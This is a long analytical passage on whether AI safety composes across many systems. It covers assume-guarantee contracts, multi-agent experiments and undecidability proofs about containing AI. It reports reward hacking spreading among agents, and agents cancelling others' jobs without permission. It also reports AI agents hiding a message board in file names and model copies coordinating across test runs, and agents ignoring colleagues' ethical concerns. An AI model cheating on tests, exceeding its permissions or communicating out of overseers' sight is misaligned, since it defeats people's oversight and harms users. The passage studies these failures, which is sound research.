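*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) includes a short proof that two communicating programs, M₁ and M₂, together satisfy a property P if M₁ satisfies P in any surroundings that satisfy an assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A. Suppose the two programs together could violate P. A would allow everything M₂ did during the violation, so M₁ could also violate P in surroundings that satisfy A, which contradicts the first condition. Conversely, whenever the combined program satisfies P, a suitable assumption exists, because a complete description of M₂ always works. However, that description may be as hard to check as the whole system.

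Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, applied the method to a NASA aircraft model with four flight computers that check one another. They wrote contracts for the computers and for the main components inside them, then used software to prove that the lower-level contracts implied the higher-level ones. They proved, for example, that the average signal to each actuator, the device that moves a control surface, stays within fixed bounds however many units fail. On a laptop, the proof took 7 seconds for the whole flight control system and 115 seconds for a single computer.

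The same reasoning could save the fishery. A company that takes 20 tonnes can count on having fish next year only if the other nine take no more than 180 between them. If all ten guarantee to take at most 20, each company's assumption follows from the other nine guarantees. The total catch is then at most 200 tonnes, and a stock of 1,000 grows by that much, so the stock never falls.

This would no longer work if each company promised to keep to 20 tonnes only in years when the others do. If all ten took 30, nobody's condition would hold, so the fish would run out without anyone breaking the promise. Backes and colleagues describe the same problem in engineering, where two components can each rely on the other's guarantee without either guarantee being independently established. Their software avoids this by putting the components in order. A component may rely on what any component guaranteed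 at an earlier moment, but at the present moment it may rely only on components that come before it in the order. The fishing companies could similarly avoid the circularity if each promised to keep to 20 tonnes unconditionally in the first year, and in every later year as long as everyone had kept to the limit the year before.

Researchers have begun to write contracts for AI agents. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent guarantees to issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about the limit. If a hacker corrupts that service, the agent can keep to its contract and still refund far too much money.

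Contracts can also allow for some chance of failure. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks for a single agent, such as a robot in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules, the second checks that conditions in the building allow the plan, and the third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the first layer works 99 per cent of the time, and each later layer works 99 per cent of the time when the layers before it have worked, all three work about 97 per cent of the time. Bensalem and colleagues call extending this design to many agents the field's most important unfinished work.

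### Why open societies rarely meet the condition

An aircraft has a fixed list of parts and one manufacturer that can refuse any part that fails to meet its contract, whereas anyone can add a part to an open society. Suppose the ten fishing companies keep to 20 tonnes each, but an eleventh, which they may have no power to stop, arrives and also takes 20. The total is now 220 tonnes, and the fish run out in year 14, although the newcomer has taken no more than anyone else.

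The parts may also affect one another through channels that nobody listed. According to Anderson, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a hidden message board by writing messages in file names on an internal system. The UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. In both cases, a contract that assumed the agents were working independently would have been wrong, and reading the contract would not have revealed the error.

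The contracts themselves are hard to write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking what AI agents do. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of AI translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Even a correct rule about single actions may not make a whole task safe. In another reviewed study, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Companies would face these problems for every agent their contract covered, and would have to revise the contract each time a developer updated a model.

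Some parts of society, such as air traffic control and fishing quotas, come closer to meeting the condition because they restrict who may take part and check what participants do. Assume-guarantee reasoning therefore shows what a global solution might look like, but it can't show that people will manage to build one. There are also mathematical obstacles, since some problems in designing distributed systems are undecidable even when one designer controls every part.

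### Teams compared with single agents

The imaginary fishing AIs and hospital agents do exactly what their operators want. Real AI agents are less reliable, and researchers have begun to test whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to teams of AI agents and to single agents running the same model. In ten tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these on real cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits, an aim that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection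 in which false stories attracted more views, and the other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

An AI grader scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the clients' business goals better than the single agents did but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the work more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 1 also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

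The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to do them without considering ethics. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in the conversation.

The gap also depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working in a team, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. This is weak evidence that good behaviour carries over to teams, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

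In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes using five Claude models. Each software team had one manager and eight coders. The sepsis program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, so no program could do both, and each one showed which goal its makers had favoured. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

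The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior from the model's capability or from its results on the other task.

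Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each leave a problem for somebody else. An AI read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams, but adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer significant. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the adjustment can't prove that they caused the gap. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

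Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and to within a few points of that level on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

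The safety lead is a controller whose target covers the whole program instead of one piece of it. A company can appoint such a lead whenever it likes, but ten rival fishing companies would first have to agree on whom to appoint and what powers to grant.

### How cheating spreads

A team can also make its members behave worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to write code aimed at passing the faulty test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway.

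When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the record still cheated.

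In the first round of one experiment, 33 per cent of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when they saw the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a single cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, but no labels showed whether it had been accepted. Over four rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Multiplying out the failure rate of one isolated agent, as in the case of the million independent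 systems, would have given a badly wrong estimate for these networks.

Warnings slowed the spread of cheating, which reached only 12 per cent when honest agents in the network posted messages about the faulty test. In small teams, a warning helped much less if it came after the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 per cent of the agents still cheated. To stop one failure from spreading, an operator has to catch it before other agents see it succeed.

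The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model. The cheating also did not always spread. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

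### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person, which makes them more like the fishing companies than like a software team, whose members share a goal. In its 77 scenarios, people's agents had to share something scarce. Researchers shared a budget for AI computing, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or travellers shared an order or a booking. In each scenario, the experimenters compared a team that had one agent per user with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody.

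The table shows results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers' queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

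The experimenters checked whether the final version of each shared order or booking honoured one user's request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The fishing AIs failed by taking too much, but these agents' failures mostly look more like poor coordination than conflicting aims. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the shared orders, the user's request nearly always went to the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent often had not received it when it paid. Some agents did conflict. With the computing budget, those running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs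 with this interference usually scored higher, so judging the group by its total output would have rewarded it.

Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget, and in groups of four or eight users some teams with a lead did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, agents needed firmer instructions, including one to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering them something else. With these instructions, Opus 5 teams reached 95.3 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84.3. For shared orders, putting a lead in charge of payment barely helped, but a check that stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages fixed 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed. The researchers warn that a team lead won't always be available in systems that nobody designed.

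### Großmann's claim that alignment does not compose

Großmann argues from such evidence that alignment does not compose, so people who have aligned individual agents would have to establish alignment again for teams, and again for the societies that contain those teams. His examples include the work of Shen and colleagues, De Marzo and colleagues' study of conformity, and an experiment by Bajaj and colleagues in which groups of agents with the same models and prompts reached different decisions when the agents acted in a different order.

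He cautions that the studies he reviews define alignment in different ways, and that none of them shows its agents were perfectly aligned before they began to interact. A team might therefore do badly because its members had flaws that did not show up when each agent was tested alone.

Vaid's results can be read this way. The disturbances an operator must plan for include the behaviour of other systems, so an agent that breaks its instructions after seeing a teammate cheat was never fully under local control. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same cheating and followed the rules. The remedy for contagion may then be better local control, with tests that expose each agent to misbehaving agents before anyone relies on it.

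No such remedy is available for the fishery, where every AI already does exactly what its owner wants. The fishery and Spera's counterexample prove that a system can fail even when all its parts are flawless. The experiments cannot prove this, but they show that groups of real agents can behave much worse than tests of single agents would suggest.

Safe systems can still combine into a safe whole. The contracts for the flight computers did add up to a safe system, teams running on Opus 4.5 behaved almost as well as single agents on two of the three types of task, and clinic teams with good instructions did better than a coordinator. Großmann's claim is right if it means that nobody can infer that a society is safe from the safety of its machines without examining how those machines interact. Showing that the global version has no solution would require ruling out every arrangement of the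 parts, including those with enforceable quotas or a safety lead.

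## Undecidability arguments and how they change with many systems

There are infinitely many possible arrangements of AI systems, so nobody can rule them all out by examining each one. But computer scientists have known since the 1930s how to rule out infinitely many programs with a single proof, and several writers have applied this technique to the control problem. Most of their arguments are about one machine. Whether having many machines makes the problem harder depends largely on what each party can observe.

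### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether the program halts. Such a procedure could, for example, settle Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture from 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds a counterexample, so the conjecture is true if and only if the program never halts.

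Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose one did, called H. A programmer could then use H to build another program, Q. Given the text of any program, Q uses H to predict whether that program halts when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. When Q is run on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about Q either way, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

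A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. Individual cases may still be easy. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly halt.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended the result to nearly everything people might want to know about what a program does. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof hides a halting question inside a new program, which first runs some program T and goes on to behave in the relevant way only if T finishes. A perfect test for the property would then reveal whether T halts. (If a program that never gives any output already has the property, the same trick works with the opposite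 property.)

### A perfect harm-checker

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this trick to argue that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligence. They suppose, generously, that people have already stated exactly what counts as harm. Let R be the superintelligence's program and D its input, which may describe the whole state of the world. A checker, Harm(R, D), must decide whether running R on D would harm people. A controller then blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if no. They prove that no such checker exists.

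1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and is right about every program and every input.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm. Given a program T and an input I, it runs T on I. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
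4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm, with T and I as its input. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

The proof is correct, but it is about programs in general, and HaltHarm is not a superintelligence. To apply the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and that it can carry out HarmHumans.

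Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump and can run any program, including HaltHarm, and a mechanical limiter caps the pump's daily dose. Even if it is undecidable whether the AI will ever order an overdose, it is easy to prove that the pump will never deliver one, because the proof depends only on the limiter. The theorem rules out predicting what every program will do, but preventing a particular harm sometimes requires no prediction. The limiter would not stop the AI from withholding insulin, though, or from persuading a nurse to inject more. Such a guarantee covers only the harmful actions that somebody thought to block, and a superintelligence connected to the internet would have many others available.

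Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people couldn't even decide whether a machine is superintelligent. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that the theorem covers only a program's inputs and outputs. Speed seems to be part of intelligence, since few people would have been impressed by a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question, and Rice's theorem does not apply to speed. Fox thinks containment also depends on more than inputs and outputs. A program could write a secret into its memory and then erase it, leaking the secret to anyone watching the memory without giving it as an output. Fox therefore considers the undecidability of containment unproved. But the HaltHarm proof does not rely on Rice's theorem, and Fox expects containment to turn out undecidable anyway, so the objection offers little reassurance.

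### What the proof assumes

Each assumption in the harm-checker proof excludes something that engineers might do instead.

| Assumption | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| The checker must deal with any program anyone could write | Engineers can choose a program that they know how to prove safe |
| Programs may use unlimited memory and time | A checker can settle every case in principle, but may take far too long |
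| One fixed checker must handle all cases | People can invent new methods for cases that the old ones can't settle |
| The checker must always answer and never be wrong | A checker can block everything that it can't prove safe |

The last row matters most in practice. A cautious checker never lets a harmful program run, but it also blocks some harmless ones. Improving the rules can't eliminate all of these mistaken blocks, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states. Suppose a rulebook did certify every safe program and no others. A checker could search for a certificate while also running the program in a perfect simulation and watching for harm. It would eventually find one or the other, and so decide whether the program is safe, which is undecidable in general.

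If a machine has finite memory, a checker can in principle determine whether it will ever stop, but the check can take too many steps to be practical. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it is still running after 2^M steps and has received nothing new from outside, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same loop forever. A checker could therefore run the machine and count the steps, but for a million bits of memory, about 125 kilobytes, 2^M has 301,030 digits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) classes the finite problem as PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

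The proof therefore rules out a universal test but leaves open the possibility of building one system and proving it safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers verify some programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

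People can write provably safe programs in a general programming language, so the language itself is not an obstacle. Having the world as an input is a more serious difficulty. Nobody can see a way to prove that a program with this input is safe, which makes such a proof impossible in Yudkowsky's second sense, but the theorem does not make it impossible in his first.

### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no test works on every possible AI, and conclude that developers shouldn't build arbitrary AIs. They start with a finite set of components, each proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

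An ordinary feed-forward neural network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers, is a simple example of this approach. Each layer performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so each layer halts, and so does any finite stack of them. If the input is always L bits long, a tester can in principle try all 2^L inputs. For 100 bits that is about 10^30 inputs, so Melo and colleagues suggest a filter as a more practical option. A second program, the judge, checks every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. For the insulin pump, the judge might replace any order above the maximum dose with a standard one.

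The guarantee depends on the network finishing. A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends the text, which might never happen, so developers impose a maximum length. But an agent that calls the model in a loop could still run forever. Melo and colleagues would give the whole agent a step counter, or another mechanism that forces it after a set time into a final state that it can't leave.

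The guarantee requires a limit on the program's inputs as well as halting. Melo and colleagues have such a limit because they fix the input's length. Without one, a program could receive a number n, run T for n steps, and order an overdose only if T has finished by then. This program always halts, but whether any value of n produces an overdose depends on whether T halts, which is undecidable. A pump can meet the input condition fairly easily. An agent that is supposed to run a hospital for years, reading whatever arrives, would have to work in limited sessions, and somebody would have to show that years of individually safe sessions are also safe as a whole.

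Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can always halt without being aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that checks one output at a time could also approve a series of outputs that are harmful only in combination, like the two hospital agents' permissions in Spera's theorem.

### What testing cannot certify

Most developers test their systems rather than proving them safe or building them from proven parts. In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) asks what anyone could certify if good behaviour had an exact definition, though Agarwal doubts that it can have one. The paper's main theorem is that no certification procedure can be sound, general and quick at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general one certifies every aligned system and covers every possible input. A quick one has a running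 time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

The argument about testing starts from the fact that testers can try only a finite list of inputs. A second system could give the same answers on that list and behave badly on some other input. Testers who see only the answers can't tell the two systems apart, however powerful their computers are. Agarwal calculates a minimum miss rate for a simple case in which behaviour changes at one hidden threshold. If an adversary may choose where the threshold lies, a sound tester who makes n queries has a miss rate of at least 1/(2(n + 1)). With 999 queries the minimum is 1 in 2,000, and more queries lower it but never bring it to zero.

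This argument assumes that the tester sees only answers. Agarwal presents the assumption as a consequence of limited time, but it doesn't follow, because a verifier with limited time can also read the program. Agarwal's opening example, a sorting program, shows this. Nobody accepts such a program just because it has sorted many lists correctly. A short proof about its code covers every possible list.

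Reading a neural network is harder, and here Agarwal relies on results about computing time. Checking a feed-forward network is NP-hard, so it would be slow in the worst case if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Agarwal describes each pair of the three properties as achievable, but for systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and general test at any speed.

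Agarwal also trained a tiny network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to keep its output at 0.5 or above whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A quick and sound method could certify this for up to 49 per cent of the region, but failed when it had to cover 64 per cent or more. The failure reflects the method more than any limit in principle. The hidden units divide the plane along at most 32 lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is a simple linear formula within each piece, so a laptop could check them all exactly. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the region, in which case no sound method could have certified the whole region.

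Agarwal describes three kinds of weaker certificates that remain possible: a slow but exact check of a small component, a guarantee for only a limited range of inputs, and a statistical estimate that may occasionally be wrong. In the definition of the local version, these correspond to a simpler system, a smaller set of disturbances D_i, and a p above zero. Agarwal's result is also part of Großmann's case against solving alignment.

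### From one program to many

Adding more programs doesn't by itself make these questions undecidable in any new way. One computer can simulate ten by running a few steps of each in turn, so a checker with access to all ten programs can treat them as a single larger one. The larger program may be far harder to check in practice, because ten systems with 1,000 states each have 10^30 joint states.

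The harm-checker proof nevertheless fits the global version better than the local one because it is about all programs. Yampolskiy quotes a definition under which the global version likewise covers all advanced AI, since a single escape might be enough to pose a threat. A company that makes one insulin pump can choose a program it knows how to verify. But the proof shows that a regulator cannot keep a promise to approve every safe program anyone submits and no unsafe ones.

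Instead of promising this, regulators can require applicants to supply a proof of safety, which is usually much easier to check than to find, and refuse any who do not. Some safe and useful programs would then never run. Whether this counts as a solution depends on B, the benefits and freedoms that a solution must preserve. If B includes the freedom to run every safe program, the regulators fail. They would also face the same enforcement problems as a ban on AI.

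Two other results do show that several controllers can face a harder problem than one. In both, the controllers share a goal, but the problem is harder because they observe different things.

### Designing programs that see different things

In the synthesis problem, an engineer writes an exact specification, and a computer must either produce a program that meets it or report that none exists. The specification for a lift might require the lift to answer every call and never open its doors between floors. The program must meet the specification whatever buttons people press. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved in 1969 that this problem is decidable for a single program that sees all the inputs.

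In 1990 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that the problem becomes undecidable with just two programs, or processes, if each sees a different part of the input and they can't communicate. As *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) explains, their proof also relies on the halting problem. It works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms and comparing their answers. Each process receives a signal to start and must then output the steps of some program T in order. If the two processes started together, the specification requires their outputs to match, and if one started a step earlier, it must be exactly one step ahead. Neither process can detect when the other started, so the only way to pass in every case is to output T's actual steps. The specification also requires the output to reach the end of T's run. Two processes can meet the specification only if T halts, so a computer that could always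 decide whether suitable processes exist would solve the halting problem.

Fifteen years later, Finkbeiner and Schewe showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that the synthesis problem is undecidable if the network contains an information fork, and decidable if it doesn't. An information fork is a pair of processes that each receive outside information that the other can't fully deduce. A pipeline, in which outside information enters at one end and each process passes messages to the next, has no fork, because every process can deduce whatever those further down the line receive. A ring of five processes that pass messages in both directions does have one. Removing one of the two processes that form the fork, or fixing its program in advance, makes the problem decidable again. So does sending both processes in Pnueli and Rosner's network a signal that only one of them used to receive.

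An undecidable problem can still have a solution. A computer can try every set of programs of size one, then size two, and so on, checking each set against the specification. This search will eventually find suitable programs if they exist, but it may go on forever if they don't, because no method can always recognise that there are none. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes a practical version, bounded synthesis, which looks only for solutions of a fixed size.

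### Two controllers with separate views

Suppose two controllers, A and B, each operate one of the two power cables that supply a town. Each sees only its own warning light, which is lit half the time, independently of the other light. If both lights are lit, exactly one cable must be off. Otherwise, the cables must be both on or both off, because a mismatch damages the equipment.

One controller that saw both lights would always get this right. Let a₀ be what A does when its light is off and a₁ what it does when its light is lit, and define b₀ and b₁ in the same way for B. To succeed every time, the two plans need

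a₀ = b₀
a₀ = b₁
a₁ = b₀
a₁ ≠ b₁.

If the first three lines hold, all four actions must be the same. This contradicts the last line, so no pair of plans always works. Of the 16 possible pairs, half succeed in three of the four cases and half in only one. Leaving both cables on all the time succeeds in three, or 75 per cent of the time.

A one-way signal showing B whether A's light is lit solves the problem completely. A leaves its cable on. B now sees both lights and switches its cable off only when both are lit. In Finkbeiner and Schewe's terms, the signal removes the information fork.

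With 16 pairs of plans, anyone can find the best pair by hand. But if each controller watches its light for ten seconds and gets a new reading every second, it could see any of 1,024 sequences, and its plan must include an action for each. A then has 2^1,024 possible plans, and so does B. A controller working alone could also see 1,024 sequences, but it can deal with them separately, working out after each one what is probably happening and what to do. A can't do this because its best action depends on what B will do after each sequence B might have seen, and B's best plan depends in turn on A's, so they have to choose their complete plans together.

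Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how hard this kind of problem is in general. The agents in their model act to maximise a total reward over a limited number of steps, fewer than the number of possible states of the world, and each agent gets only partial information. For one agent, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. For two or more agents with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, though finding a solution may take much longer.

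The proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles must cover a grid and neighbouring tiles must be compatible. Two agents each learn the position of one square, without knowing the other's, and have to name a tile for it. They lose a point if their tiles clash, so they can be sure of never losing one only if their plans describe one complete, consistent tiling. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the agents learn their positions over 40 steps, so a 40-step planning problem contains a puzzle with more than a million squares.

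No algorithm can solve every two-agent problem in polynomial time. This has been proved, but the corresponding claim for one agent is still a conjecture. No one has proved that PSPACE and NEXP are different either, although most experts think they are.

### What a civilisation would need for these results to apply

Both results assume a fixed pattern of communication, but people can change who sees what, for example when companies share incident reports or governments set up a hotline. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) shows that synthesis can be solvable even when any two processes may communicate in any direction, as long as they do so in suitably organised phases.

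But more communication doesn't always help. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two processes that send each other everything they know in every round over an unreliable link. At least one of the two messages always arrives, but a process that hears from the other can't tell whether its own message got through. Synthesis is still undecidable, and the proof uses only the processes' uncertainty about which messages arrived. If both processes always learn which messages arrived, the problem becomes decidable. Without such receipts, it is decidable only when the limits on message loss are strict enough for the processes to reach agreement repeatedly within a fixed time. Two governments with a hotline would similarly need to know that their warnings had arrived.

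Sending messages can also carry a penalty, as when bandwidth is limited or a rival might be listening. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) includes this penalty in its model. Adding communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged for every class of problem in the paper.

The results also require exact goals. Synthesis starts from a logical formula, and Bernstein and colleagues' problem starts from a numerical reward. Nobody has written down the acceptable states of the world in either form. Without an exact goal, these theorems can't show that a civilisation is uncontrollable, although a vague goal doesn't make it easier to control.

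The theorems are also about the worst case, so particular problems may be much easier. In the simplest case Goldman and Zilberstein describe, each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and the total reward is the sum of the agents' separate rewards, so each agent can plan alone. They also give fast algorithms for some less simple cases. According to them, Rabinovich and colleagues found in 2003 that even approximating the best plan stays in the NEXP range, so accepting a nearly perfect plan does not make the problem easy in general. But people often need only a plan that is good enough for their particular case. The town, for example, might accept 75 per cent while it saves for the signal wire.

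The two theorems show that no general method can find good controllers reliably or quickly when each controller has its own view. Neither shows that acceptable controllers don't exist, which would have to be true for the global version to have no solution. The agents in both theorems also share one goal and follow plans that a single designer made in advance, advantages that rival companies and governments don't have.

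### An argument from Gödel

In *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that full alignment of any sufficiently general AI is mathematically impossible. They therefore recommend an ecosystem of competing, partly aligned AIs. Their argument begins with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system capable of enough arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove.

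Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that a general intelligence must be computationally universal, meaning able to run any program. It will therefore encounter true statements it can't prove, and will have to make decisions using rules of thumb or outside data, with unpredictable results. Constraining it requires a larger formal system, which is also incomplete, so they conclude that no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee full predictability or alignment. Some simpler systems are predictable, such as those restricted to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider these too weak for general intelligence.

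The universality premise is a reasonable idealisation, although no machine with finite memory is strictly universal. The next step is weaker, because Gödel's theorem shows that some true statements have no proof, but not that "this pump never delivers an overdose" is one of them. An AI could be unable to settle a question in number theory while its owner has a proof that the limiter works.

Unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily misaligned, either. Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than any human, but its programmers can prove that it makes only legal moves. If full alignment means that people can be certain in advance about every decision in every possible situation, general AI probably can't be fully aligned. Rice's theorem already rules out a universal test for such alignment, but few people would require such certainty before calling a machine aligned.

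The claim about hierarchies of control assumes that anything constraining the AI must reason in a system at least as rich as the AI's. But a limiter does not reason, and a judge that compares a number with a maximum needs only basic arithmetic. The claim is stronger when a controller has to understand everything it controls, and stronger still when the controller is part of what it controls, as a government is part of its society.

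## Limits on a controller that is part of what it controls

A government that tries to control a civilisation full of AI could fail even if every question it faces is decidable. It may be too small, because it has far fewer people, computers and possible orders than the society it governs. It may also be too entangled with that society, because it is part of it and changes it with every order. Any controller can be too small, but a controller is certain to be part of the system it controls only in the global version.

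### Requisite variety

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated the worry about size as a law. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must cancel.

Suppose a storm can raise a reservoir by any whole number of metres from 0 to 7. The operator can leave a gate shut, or open it and lower the water by 4 metres. The table shows the final water level, in metres above or below normal.

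| Rise from the storm | Gate shut | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |

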